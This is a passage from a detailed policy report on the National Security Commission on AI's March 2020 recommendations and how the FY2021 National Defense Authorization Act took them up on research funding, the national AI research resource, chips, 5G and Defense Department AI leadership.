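# The NSCAI First Quarter Recommendations of March 2020 and Their Uptake in the FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act

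## What were the First Quarter Recommendations, and how did they reach Congress?

In March 2020, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission), a temporary federal body, sent Congress and the executive branch its First Quarter Recommendations, a set of proposals on AI and national security. The Commission wanted more public money for AI research, new lines of authority in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and changes in how the government hires and trains technical staff. It aimed the proposals mainly at the fiscal year 2021 edition of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. That edition (the Act) became Public Law 116-283 on 1 January 2021.

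### The Commission and its timetable

Congress created the Commission in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a body in March 2018. At a hearing printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Representative James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the Commission was to work out how the United States should advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" to meet its security and defense needs. The commissioners relied on the phrase "associated technologies" when they added 5G mobile networks to their March 2020 memo.

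The Commission had fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chairman. The Commission began work in March 2019 and that November sent Congress an interim report with 27 preliminary judgments, which were closer to diagnoses than to proposals. For example, the commissioners judged that AI could help with core security missions, that bureaucratic inertia threatened its adoption, and that only leadership from the top would overcome that inertia.

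The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence decided to publish recommendations every quarter, as it became confident in them, although its final report was not due until March 2021 and a typical commission would have published little before then. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the Commission explained that AI and the geopolitical situation were moving quickly, and that the 2020 budget and authorization calendar offered openings that would close. The President had just sent Congress a budget request, Congress was starting on the authorizations and appropriations for fiscal year 2021, and agencies were still spending their 2020 money. A proposal that first appeared in March 2021 would have missed all of this. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, add that the Commission chose to publish quarterly in coordination with its main intended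 readers, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA.

The memo is partial because it was produced quickly. The commissioners chose subjects they thought pressing, ready for action or foundational, and left their final judgments for 2021. They put off recommending an overall figure for the Defense Department's own AI research budget because they wanted more time to study how the department set its priorities.

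### What the memo contained

The memo has seven parts, called tabs, and each can be read on its own. The seventh, on foreign threats, is classified, and the Commission sent it separately. A typical tab describes a problem, makes a recommendation, and divides the work between the executive branch and Congress. The memo ends with two appendices, a funding table and draft bill text.

| Tab | Subject | Items | Items with draft bill text |
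|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research and development funding | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | AI in the Defense Department | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Workforce | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | Microelectronics and 5G | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | Allies and partners | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Ethical and responsible AI | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Threats (classified) | not public | not public |
| | Unclassified total | 45 | 26 |

The total of 45 counts each part of the recommendations in Tabs 4 and 5 separately. Tab 4 has three numbered recommendations, which the Commission split into twelve parts (1-1, 1-2 and so on), and Tab 5 lists six such parts under two "issues". Counting only the broad headings gives 32. Both totals give equal weight to proposals of very different scale, such as doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research and sharing ethics courses with local police.

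Staff wrote the bill text, primarily for the NDAA. They called it their "best effort" to capture what the commissioners wanted, and deferred to Congress's own drafters on the wording. Their 24 draft sections cover 26 items, since two items share a section and a third is part of a training provision. The other 19 items have no bill text, and the reasons matter when counting how many of the memo's items a statute adopted. Nine concern funding, nine are for the executive branch to carry out on its own authority (including all six on allies), and one is for Congress to pass a telecommunications bill that senators had already introduced.

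The memo's draft bill text does not always match its body. Service members who finish an approved online AI course would earn a 72-hour pass according to the body, but only a 24-hour pass according to the draft text.

In its funding table, the Commission requested both topline increases, which add new money to an agency's total budget, and reprioritization, which moves money within the existing total. It generally wanted increases for civilian agencies and reprioritization for defense agencies. The table is a poor guide to the memo's full cost because some entries read only "such sums as necessary", one $50 million request appears twice (as a footnote points out), and the classified funding requests are elsewhere.

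### Industry ties and closed meetings

The Commission prepared all this in private, which led to a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, had sought the Commission's records and information about its meetings. It received neither, and in September 2019 it sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires bodies that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their papers.

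The government first argued that the Commission was not an "agency" and so was not covered by the records law. The federal district court in Washington rejected that argument in December 2019. The government then argued that an agency cannot also be an advisory committee. The court rejected that too, in June 2020, and held that the Commission had to give the public access to both its records and its meetings. The March memo came between the two rulings, so the commissioners had settled their first set of recommendations before the court required them to open their meetings.

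The secrecy mattered more because several commissioners came from technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business, and other members were senior figures at Microsoft and Google. Schmidt was still a technical advisor to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when he testified in September 2020. Some of the Commission's proposals could clearly bring such companies business. It wanted a shared computing service for researchers to rely on partnerships with private companies instead of a government-run data center, and it wanted officials to spend time on exchange at AI companies.

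The Commission's general argument for working closely with industry was that the government could not do without it. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the government needs help from companies and academia to get the benefits of AI and limit its risks, and Schmidt told the House subcommittee that the talent and knowledge were in the private sector. That is a fair reason to have such people on a commission, but it doesn't justify closed meetings and, if anything, favors open ones. The public could at least inspect the finished product. The unclassified memo lists agencies and most of the dollar amounts, and anyone could read the bill text before Congress acted on it.

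### What a defense authorization can and cannot do

Congress sets policy and permits spending in authorization laws such as the NDAA, but it provides the money in separate appropriations laws. One of the Commission's draft sections would have authorized the Secretary of Defense to spend up to $2.5 million on a course for hiring staff. If Congress had enacted that section as written, the department would have had permission to spend but no new money. The Commission knew this, so in its memo it often addressed the Armed Services committees about policy and "appropriators" about funding.

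Provisions of an NDAA also vary in force, and the staff's drafts illustrate the range:

- **Orders.** The Secretary of Defense "shall modify" the military's entrance aptitude test within a year.
- **Permissions.** Certain commands "are authorized to waive" federal qualification standards for AI jobs. They could also decline to.
- **Goals and requests.** The Secretary "shall seek to achieve" set numbers of industry fellowships, and is to "encourage" other agencies to copy some of the department's programs.

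Language in the conference report, the document that accompanies the final bill, is weaker still. Committees use the report's explanatory statement to tell agencies what they expect, but the statement is not law. The Commission suggested wording for the statement as well. A proposal can therefore get through the process but lose most of its force if "shall" becomes "may" or a section of the bill becomes a paragraph in the report.

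This report uses three labels for what the Act did with each recommendation. *Enacted as proposed* means that the Act gives the same task to the same officials with about the same force. *Enacted in changed form* means that the Act takes up the proposal but changes who must act, how far the duty reaches or how binding it is. *Not enacted* means that the Act has no such provision, regardless of what an agency or a later Congress may have done. The labels describe the legal text, not who deserves credit for it, because the Commission was often one of several groups making similar proposals. For example, its memo cites a similar proposal for shared research computing from a group of 22 universities led by Stanford.

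### From two bills to one Act

The House and the Senate each passed an NDAA in July 2020, and the two bills included different parts of the memo. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed both bills in September. The House bill would have moved the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Defense Department's central AI office, under the Secretary of Defense and created a task force to plan the shared computing service. It would also have created a steering committee on emerging technology, but without the intelligence officials whom the Commission considered essential. The proposal that a three-star officer lead the JAIC appeared in a Senate committee report. Both bills required a strategy for microelectronics, and the Commission preferred the House version.

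Conferees from both chambers negotiate such differences and write a single text. The Commission's testimony was largely an appeal to them. The four witnesses wrote that it was "crucial" for the recommendations to reach the President's desk and become law. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* led with the steering committee and resources for university research. At the hearing on 17 September, commissioner José-Marie Griffiths named seven workforce provisions and urged Congress to keep them.

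The subcommittee was friendly, though some members pressed the witnesses. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, said there are always commissions, but the department's structure and incentives make new technology hard to absorb. She asked what structural change would be effective. Work pointed to two proposals from the memo, the steering committee and the JAIC's move. Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, complained that the Commission's first-quarter work had almost nothing on diversity and inclusion, although facial recognition systems misidentify Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. Schmidt agreed with Brown's account of the problem. The criticism was a little too sweeping, since small parts of the long memo asked for $7 million for programs at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions and warned procurement officials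 about biased products.

The conferees finished in early December, and both chambers approved their text by wide margins. President Trump vetoed it on 23 December. His main objections concerned legal protections for internet companies, the renaming of military bases and limits on troop withdrawals, and were unrelated to the Commission's proposals. The House voted to override the veto on 28 December and the Senate on 1 January 2021, which made the bill law. Congress appropriated the government's funds for the year in a separate act, which the President had signed on 27 December.

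### How the sponsors and the Commission described the result

In 2020, the most widely cited count of provisions based on the first-quarter memo was 11. Langevin gave that figure for the House bill at the House Armed Services Committee hearing and said most of the provisions were about the workforce. Stefanik, who sponsored them with Langevin, referred to 11 amendments and called this "a remarkable achievement". Both were describing the House bill three months before the final text existed, so the figure does not show how many provisions became law. Eleven is about a quarter of the memo's 45 items and nearly half of its 24 draft sections, but one provision can cover more than one item. Neither member listed the 11 provisions in opening remarks.

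At that point, Schmidt and colleagues put the number of proposals the Commission had made at "over 80", and said only that "several" were reflected in the two bills. The Commission's first memo had 45 recommended actions and its second, of July 2020, had 35. The total of 80 suggests that the Commission was counting each sub-recommendation separately. Counted that way, even a large number of adopted proposals would look modest as a percentage.

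After enactment, the sponsors were vaguer about how many of the recommendations the Act included. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, covered a conference in March 2021 at which Stefanik said that they had worked to integrate "many" of them. Langevin singled out the growth of the AI workforce as a highlight, but neither gave a number. MeriTalk listed the National AI Initiative Act, a separate bill to coordinate federal AI research, among the recommendations that had made it in, although the March memo does not mention it. The total depends heavily on whether such related measures are counted. The Commission welcomed that bill, and the House version included the task force on shared computing, but most of the bill's contents were never among the 45 items.

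## What did the memo ask for in research money, computing access and chips, and what was enacted?

The memo opened by asking Congress to roughly double federal spending on AI research outside the Defense Department, to about $2 billion in fiscal year 2021. It also asked for a shared computing service for researchers, more work on advanced chips, and help in building a rival to Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G equipment. The Act has provisions on all of these subjects, but most of them came from bills with other sponsors, and the research money depended on appropriators.

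### The case for doubling

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used the President's fiscal year 2020 request of $973 million for non-defense AI research as its baseline. About two-thirds of that was for dedicated AI programs and the rest for AI work within other computing fields. Agencies began counting AI research this way only in 2019, so the Commission had no long-term data to compare it with.

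The memo's best evidence came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science. In 2017 the NSF funded $122 million of core AI research and left $174 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. In 2018 it increased its funding to $165 million, but the unfunded amount still rose to $185 million. The commissioners added that federal funding for computer science had risen 12.7 percent in five years, while tenure-track positions had risen 118 percent. The second figure comes from a study of job advertisements, which show what departments hope to hire. The commissioners feared that professors without grants would leave for industry, leaving fewer people to train students.

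The 2018 backlog is a good argument for giving the NSF more money, but a weaker one for the full billion, since it would account for less than a fifth of that. The commissioners gave no comparable count of good unfunded projects for the other agencies. They justified NASA's share partly by pointing out that other agencies' AI budgets had grown in 2020 and NASA's had not.

The baseline also makes the request look larger than it was. According to the *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* from NITRD, the program through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research, the President requested $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2021, 34.4 percent more than Congress had enacted for 2020. The enacted 2020 figure was therefore about $1.1 billion, and $2 billion would have been an increase of roughly 80 percent over it. The White House had also promised to double AI research by 2022. The Commission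 wanted to do so a year sooner and insisted that the money be new.

The Commission insisted on new money because the President's budget would have raised AI spending while cutting federal research overall by 9 percent, the NSF by 6 percent and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 17 percent. The Commission pointed out that AI depends on advances in other fields, such as mathematics. The same budget would have closed the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, to which the Commission wanted to give $25 million for AI.

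### The split by agency and the funding table

The Commission divided the money as follows:

| Recipient | Amount | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $450 million | $300 million for core AI grants, $100 million for AI research institutes, $50 million for chip research |
| Energy Department | $300 million | $150 million for the Office of Science, $100 million for the nuclear security laboratories, $50 million for two smaller offices |
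| National Institutes of Health | $125 million | AI in biomedicine, neuroscience and responses to pandemics |
| Fellowships and scholarships | $100 million | Students and faculty, through four agencies |
| NASA | $75 million | Autonomous operations in space |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $50 million | Standards and testing |

These amounts add up to $1.1 billion, which the commissioners rounded to "approximately $1 billion". They wanted agencies to favor six research areas:

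- machine learning that needs few or no labeled examples, or that carries over from one task to another
- methods for testing and verifying AI systems
- systems that keep working under adverse conditions
- situations in which many AI systems and people interact
- AI for simulation and design
- systems that interpret a scene from several kinds of data at once

The commissioners did not say how much each area should get.

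The funding table at the back of the memo mixes new money, transfers and one plain endorsement. The figures below separate these, are in millions of dollars, and leave out the open-ended entries.

| Part of the memo | Topline increases | Reprioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Research (Tab 1) | 1,013 | 121 |
| Workforce (Tab 3) | 55 | 71.5 |
| Chips (Tab 4) | 0 | 270 to 320 |
| Total | 1,068 | about 463 to 513 |

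These totals leave out $597 million for a Defense Department program on trustworthy chips, because the Commission only urged Congress to grant what the President had already requested. For a chip research program listed at $500 million, they count only the increase over the $250 million to $300 million it already received each year. Counted this way, about 95 percent of the new money was for research.

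The Commission listed five NSF fellowship programs, at $36 million, $14 million, $6 million, $4 million and $3 million. These add up to $63 million, but the table gives the total as $79 million. Nothing in the memo shows whether the total is wrong or an item is missing. Fellowships at all four agencies come to $109 million with the smaller NSF figure and $125 million with the larger. The smaller sum is closer to the $100 million given in the body of the memo, so the totals above use it.

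### What Congress authorized and what agencies received

The Act's AI research money is in Division E, the National AI Initiative Act. For fiscal year 2021, the division authorizes $868 million for the NSF (section 5401) and $200 million for the Energy Department (section 5501), according to the U.S. Code. It also authorizes $64 million for NIST (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*) and $10 million for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (govinfo). The total is $1.14 billion.

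The doubling that the Commission proposed counts as not enacted. The Commission wanted $1 billion on top of existing budgets, whereas the sums in the NDAA are ceilings for whole programs, including work that agencies were already doing. The ceilings also rise slowly through fiscal year 2025, by about 5 percent a year for the NSF, 7 percent for the Energy Department and 10 percent for NIST. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), which covers every AI provision in the conference report, lists no research program for NASA or the National Institutes of Health.

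Some smaller research requests were more successful. The Commission asked for $100 million for the NSF's AI research institutes. Section 5201, as codified in the U.S. Code, establishes the institutes in law, with renewable five-year awards, but only "subject to the availability of funds". The Energy Department's program covers simulation, robustness and verification, which overlap with three of the six priority areas. The Commission also complained that agencies would not publish their AI budgets until the summer, too late to help appropriators. According to the U.S. Code, Section 5103 now requires a yearly budget report to Congress on spending by agency.

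Actual spending is harder to determine, because agencies total their AI research after the fact from many programs. It is very unlikely to have reached $2 billion in fiscal year 2021. FedScoop reported that the administration requested only $1.7 billion for civilian AI research for the following year, by which the White House had promised to double that funding.

Later totals are larger but cover more. NITRD put AI research across its member agencies at $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2022 and $3.1 billion in 2023. The latest figure is the $2.8 billion requested for fiscal year 2026 (NITRD, 2026). That total includes the Defense Department, so comparing it with the $973 million does not show that civilian research nearly tripled. Congress may have provided more than the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that all five agencies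 it examined received more research money for 2026 than the President had sought.

### The National AI Research Resource

By 2020 much AI research needed computing power and large data sets that mainly private companies held. The commissioners estimated that a leading model cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and run, which was already too much for most academics. They proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would give researchers and students computing power, government data in usable form, and technical help.

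The Commission asked for a task force to design a National AI Research Resource and a five-year pilot to test it. The Act created the task force in section 5106 but left out the pilot. The comparison below uses the Commission's draft and the text in the U.S. Code.

| | Commission's proposal | Section 5106 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The heads of the NSF and the White House science office | The same |
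| Members | Government, academic and commercial experts, number left open | 12: four from government, four from universities, four from private organizations |
| Starting date | Task force in place within 30 days | Members appointed within 120 days |
| Task | Plan a pilot and write a roadmap | Study whether the NAIRR is feasible and advisable, and write a roadmap |
| Deadline | 180 days | Interim report 12 months after the appointments, final report six months later |
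| Next step | An agency runs a five-year pilot | Task force dissolves 90 days after its final report |
| Money | $25 million for the first year | None |

Under the Act's schedule, the final report could take 22 months, compared with six under the Commission's draft. Congress also told the task force to consider whether the country should have a NAIRR at all, which the Commission had treated as settled. The Act is better on safeguards because it requires the task force to assess privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and to consult civil rights and disability rights groups. The Commission's draft included none of these requirements. Congress enacted the proposal in changed form, without the part that would have given researchers computing time.

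When the task force started work, MeriTalk reported that the group's final report was due in November 2022. The task force delivered it in January 2023 and recommended that Congress build the NAIRR, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden, rather than Congress, ordered a pilot in October 2023. The NSF opened it in January 2024, almost four years after the memo, with computing time and other help from federal agencies and technology companies.

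A permanent NAIRR has taken longer still. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), reproduced by ETO AGORA, cited the task force's recommendation, as did a later House bill, H.R. 2385. In June 2026, a substitute text for H.R. 2385 from the House Science Committee (2026) still proposed to establish the NAIRR in law, under an operator chosen by the NSF. Meanwhile, Congress has funded a similar effort at the Energy Department. A note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9461* records $150 million for AI models that the department is to share with scientists through an "American science cloud".

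### Chips

The commissioners worried that although the United States designed the best chips, it could no longer make them at scale. The government therefore relied on foreign factories, where someone might steal a design or tamper with a chip. The commissioners also expected chips to improve more slowly, because manufacturers had improved them by shrinking the transistors and the smallest features were now about 25 atoms wide.

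To address the chip supply problem, the commission proposed a survey of sites for a new kind of factory. A plant for the government alone would cost about $20 billion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had a cheaper idea, called split manufacturing. A private company would make the basic circuit elements on the same production line as its commercial chips. A secure line would then add the wiring that determines what a government chip does, which would keep the sensitive part of the design on that line. The company and the government would share the cost. The survey would take 12 to 18 months and estimate the project's total cost.

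To address the slowdown in chip progress, the Commission wanted basic research into alternatives such as stacked chips and chips that use light. Its largest request was to raise the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, the main chip research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to $500 million a year. A Pentagon advisory board had recommended $450 million in 2018, but DARPA had been requesting less for the program each year since 2019, even as its overall budget request grew. The Commission wrote no bill text for this increase, which would have come from the existing defense budget.

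The memo included draft bill text for two microelectronics strategies. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to plan for the military's and intelligence agencies' supply of advanced chips. A panel under the Secretary of Commerce would write a wider national strategy covering research, trade and export controls on chipmaking machines. Both were to consider a national laboratory for chip research, with an incubator for startups that could not afford access to a factory.

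The Act's semiconductor title, which begins at section 9901, goes well beyond the memo's requests. Section 9906 adopts a modified version of the Commission's proposal for a national strategy, assigning it to a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body. The same section provides for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where the Commission had asked only for a study of a laboratory. Section 9902 sets up a federal grant program for companies that build chip factories in the United States. Nothing in the memo's public tabs resembles this program, and the closest request is for a site survey for a single plant.

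The title authorized the factory grants but did not fund them. Congress funded them in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided about $52 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives.

### 5G

The commissioners included 5G because they expected AI systems to depend on fast, secure wireless networks. The United States had one-fifteenth as many 5G base stations as China, partly because the military used much of the mid-band spectrum, the radio frequencies that combine good range with high speed. The Commission therefore wanted more research on spectrum sharing and wider use of it. It cited an existing arrangement in which the Navy has first claim on a band, companies that buy licenses come next, and anyone else can register to use what is left.

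On 5G, the memo asked Congress only to pass the USA Telecommunications Act, a bill with $750 million for research on 5G technology, including open radio networks. In an ordinary network, the radio equipment works only with other equipment from the same manufacturer. Open standards would let a phone company combine parts from several suppliers. The radio network makes up 60 to 65 percent of the cost of owning a mobile network, according to a paper the commissioners cited from Samsung, which sells such equipment and so was not a neutral source. Huawei's main advantage was cheap proprietary hardware.

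Section 9202 of the Act carries out much of the bill. It creates one fund for grants to develop open wireless equipment and another for joint work with allies. The bill was again enacted in changed form, because the funds started with no money. In 2022, Congress put $1.5 billion into the first fund, twice the amount in the original bill.

### Whose proposals were they?

The Commission supported the wireless fund by endorsing an existing bill from six senators, led by Mark Warner of Virginia, whom the memo credits by name.

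The National AI Initiative Act drew even less on the Commission's work. Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced it on 12 March 2020, before the memo was finished, since the memo cites a web page dated 29 March. Both aimed to increase research spending, but the Commission did not claim credit for the bill. In October 2020, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described the first-quarter work on research as the doubling, the six priority areas and the NAIRR pilot.

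Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act, the basis of the NDAA's semiconductor title, in June 2020, after the memo was public. The Commission may well have helped the case for a national chip strategy, which it had drafted in detail and its witnesses pressed for in September. The factory grants, which later received most of the money, came from the bill's sponsors, not the Commission.

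Credit for the NAIRR is the hardest to assign, because several groups can fairly claim it. Stanford led the universities' proposal for shared computing that the memo cites. MeriTalk SLG reported that a group of universities then backed a separate NAIRR task force bill, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, says it had "a leading role" in shaping the provision. The wording of section 5106, however, is largely the Commission's. The Act's definition of the NAIRR matches the one in the Commission's draft almost word for word, except that "cloud-based system" became "system". The definition of "ownership" and much of the list of technical capabilities also match. The shared wording doesn't establish who had the idea, but it does show that the people who wrote the law had the staff's draft or a text very close to it.

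## How did the memo want AI to be led and governed, and what was enacted?

The commissioners also wanted to change who was in charge of AI in the Defense Department and how national security agencies documented and bought AI systems. The Act includes weakened forms of two of their three leadership proposals: a steering committee of top officials and a higher reporting line for the JAIC, the department's central AI office. Congress closely followed one of their ethics proposals, a review of how agencies buy AI, but applied it only to the Defense Department.

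### The case for pressure from the top

By 2020 some parts of the department had working AI projects, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found that these successes were not changing the department as a whole. It blamed unclear lines of authority, poor infrastructure and a slow purchasing system. Several review teams had already studied those problems, but they had worked within the department's existing structure, and the commissioners expected the resulting fixes to make individual offices more efficient without changing much else. The commissioners concluded that the most senior officials had to push for change.

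The diagnosis is plausible, but the unclassified memo has little evidence for it. The commissioners named no AI project that had stalled because it lacked a senior sponsor. They relied mostly on historical examples. In the 1970s, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and Under Secretary William Perry led a group that helped introduce stealth aircraft and precision-guided munitions. In 2014, the department set up the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel to look for new technical and operational advantages over well-armed rivals. Its three leaders were the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the country's second-ranking intelligence official (the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence) and the second-ranking military officer (the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff).

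Department leaders dissolved the panel in 2018 and folded its work into the wider effort to carry out a new defense strategy. The commissioners thought this was a mistake and wrote that events since then had shown the need for such a body, but they did not describe those events. Robert Work, the Commission's vice chairman, had been Deputy Secretary when the panel began, so he was recommending a body much like one he had helped to lead. He therefore knew more than most about what the panel had achieved, but also had a reason to judge it favorably.

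### The steering committee

The Commission's first proposal was a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, with the same three leaders as the old panel, to bring together the civilian side of the Pentagon, the uniformed military and the intelligence agencies. Other members would include under secretaries, the vice chiefs of the military services and the director of the JAIC. The committee would review threats from AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other new fields, and match technical solutions to the military's most urgent problems.

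In the body of the memo, the commissioners wanted the committee to be able to direct changes to existing programs and find money for risky prototypes. The staff's draft bill text only let it develop a strategy, assess threats and make recommendations, so the proposal was somewhat weaker by the time Congress saw it.

The commissioners acknowledged that the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence could have created the committee without a new law. They wanted a law so that the committee would survive a change of leadership, which the 2014 panel had not. The table compares their draft with section 236 of the Act (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021) and with the version Congress adopted a year later (AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*).

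| | Commission's draft | Section 236 of the Act | After the FY2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The law itself creates the committee | The Secretary of Defense "may" create it | The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence "may jointly" create it |
| Chairs | Deputy Secretary, Vice Chairman, Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence | None named | The same three as in the draft |
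| Members from outside the Defense Department | Intelligence officials | None | Intelligence officials |
| Recommendations go to | The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary | Both |
| Expiry | None | 1 October 2024 | 1 October 2025 |

The Act's list of duties for the committee follows the Commission's draft closely. Both texts cover "organizational change, concept and capability development, and technology investments", in that order. Congress added some useful detail, such as advice on whether the department had enough money and staff. But the Commission's draft required the Secretary to set up the committee, while section 236 only permits it. This change removed most of the proposal's value, because the Secretary already had the power to set up such a committee.

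The omission of the intelligence agencies began with the House bill, which, according to *FY21 NDAA* (Thomas, 2020), gave the third chair to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. That official works for the Secretary of Defense and cannot commit agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. The final Act kept the under secretary as a member but named no chairs. The 2022 amendment gave the Commission almost everything it had asked for on membership and leadership, but kept the word "may", which left the committee optional.

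No meeting of the committee seems to be on the public record. Section 236 did not require it to report to Congress, so it could have met without leaving a public trace. Congress was later firmer about a different committee. The compromise text of the fiscal 2026 NDAA would require the Secretary to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Its subject, the military implications of artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI, is narrower than the one the Commission had in mind.

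### Who the JAIC's director would answer to

In early 2020 the JAIC's director reported to the department's Chief Information Officer, who runs its computer systems. The commissioners wanted the director to report to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate this oversight to the Deputy Secretary but no lower. They argued that the military services would cooperate more readily with an office that had the Secretary's attention. The director was already the department's senior official for AI, and the Secretary had called AI the top technology priority, so reporting to the Chief Information Officer did not suit the director's role. Under their proposal, the JAIC would take charge of AI applications, and the Chief Information Officer would modernize the department's other digital systems.

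The Commission cited as a precedent the Strategic Capabilities Office, which the department founded in 2012 to find new military uses for technology. For a time its director reported to the Deputy Secretary, and the Commission credited that access with helping the office prove its worth. The department later moved the office down the hierarchy, and Congress moved it back up in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. The example shows how easily a department can undo a reporting line, which supports writing one into law.

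Thomas quotes the Trump administration as saying that it "strongly objects" to the House provision raising the center to the Deputy Secretary's level. Congress raised it anyway. Section 232 made the director report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority", but only for two years from enactment. The Deputy Secretary could extend the arrangement by notifying Congress at least 30 days before the period ended. The Commission's draft had no time limit, so this proposal was also enacted in changed form. The limit may have been a concession to the administration.

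In other respects the Act gave the JAIC more than the Commission had requested. Section 232 required regulations within 180 days to let the director find, use and share data and models held by the military services. That could matter as much as the reporting line, since a central AI office can do little without access to data. The director also gained authority to buy AI systems worth up to $75 million a year, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The commissioners had complained about the purchasing system but had not asked for this power in the memo's public tabs.

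### The three-star director

The JAIC's first director, a three-star general, planned to retire in the summer of 2020, and the department was considering a civilian successor. The commissioners wanted another three-star general or admiral with experience in military operations. They argued that such an officer could deal with the services at a senior level and would understand what troops needed from AI. They intended this as a short-term measure to protect a young organization and wanted to leave room for a civilian director later.

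The draft text was narrower than the recommendation. It set the rank of any "officer appointed to serve as Director" but did not mention operational experience. Read literally, it would not have ruled out a civilian.

Congress did not enact the rank requirement. Subtitle C, which contains the Act's main provisions on the JAIC, has no such rule, and Stanford HAI lists none elsewhere in the Act. Section 231 is a weaker measure with the same aim. It requires the JAIC to report on whether assigning service members to the center strengthens its ties with the services, and whether those assignments harm their careers. The JAIC still had a director of the recommended rank for a time, because Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took the post in October 2020.

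### What replaced the JAIC

In 2022, about a year and a half after the Act, the department merged the JAIC with its data and digital services offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office's first permanent head was a civilian, Craig Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Act's reporting rule covered the JAIC "or any successor", so it applied to the new office, but its guaranteed two years ended at the start of 2023.

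In August 2025 the department placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This again put an official between the head of AI and the Deputy Secretary, the arrangement the Commission had objected to in 2020.

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer lead the AI activities that section 232 had partly assigned to the JAIC's director. The amendment would update the statute to reflect an office that had by then existed for four years.

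### Ethical purchasing: a close match

In February 2020, a month before the memo, the Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI. The commissioners wanted to make such principles routine practice at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. One of their six proposals, to add ethics to general AI courses, was part of their plan for staff training. The others concerned purchasing, record-keeping, outside advice and the police.

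The Commission argued that officials buying AI products cannot judge them without technical, legal and ethical knowledge. A buyer without that knowledge would not think to ask, for example, whether people could still be identified in a data set after the vendor had removed their names. The commissioners praised a DARPA research program in which lawyers and ethicists worked with engineers on the design of a military AI system. They wanted each agency to assess, within 180 days, whether it had such experts and whether its buyers consulted them.

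Section 235 of the Act matches this proposal. It sets the same deadline and covers the same questions: whether the department has ethical, legal and technical expertise, whether it should hire outside consultants, and whether its purchasing process encourages or requires officials to consult experts. Congress also kept the draft's phrase "quantitative and qualitative", but asked for standards rather than metrics.

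Congress enacted the draft provision in changed form. Section 235 binds only the Secretary of Defense, while the draft would also have bound the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress was stricter about reporting, since the Act requires a briefing whatever the result, while the draft required an agency to report to Congress only if it found a gap.

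Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's ethics staff, welcomed section 235. In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), she cited it among the new requirements that could support the department's ethical principles. The section requires an assessment and a briefing, but it does not stop the department from buying a system that falls short of those principles.

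Section 6602 of a later NDAA requires the heads of the intelligence agencies to track the fairness, safety and transparency of the AI they buy or build, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. This duty concerns how the systems perform, whereas the one the Commission proposed concerned whether the agency has the right experts.

### Documentation and outside advice: similar aims

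The commissioners wanted a single documentation strategy for all four groups of agencies. Officials often inherit data and models from someone else, and they need to know whether a system suits a new use. A model that worked well under one set of test conditions may fail under another. Under the draft, NIST, the federal standards agency, would lead a working group and issue the strategy within 180 days. It would cover three things:

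- **Data:** where it came from, why someone collected it and what uses are authorized
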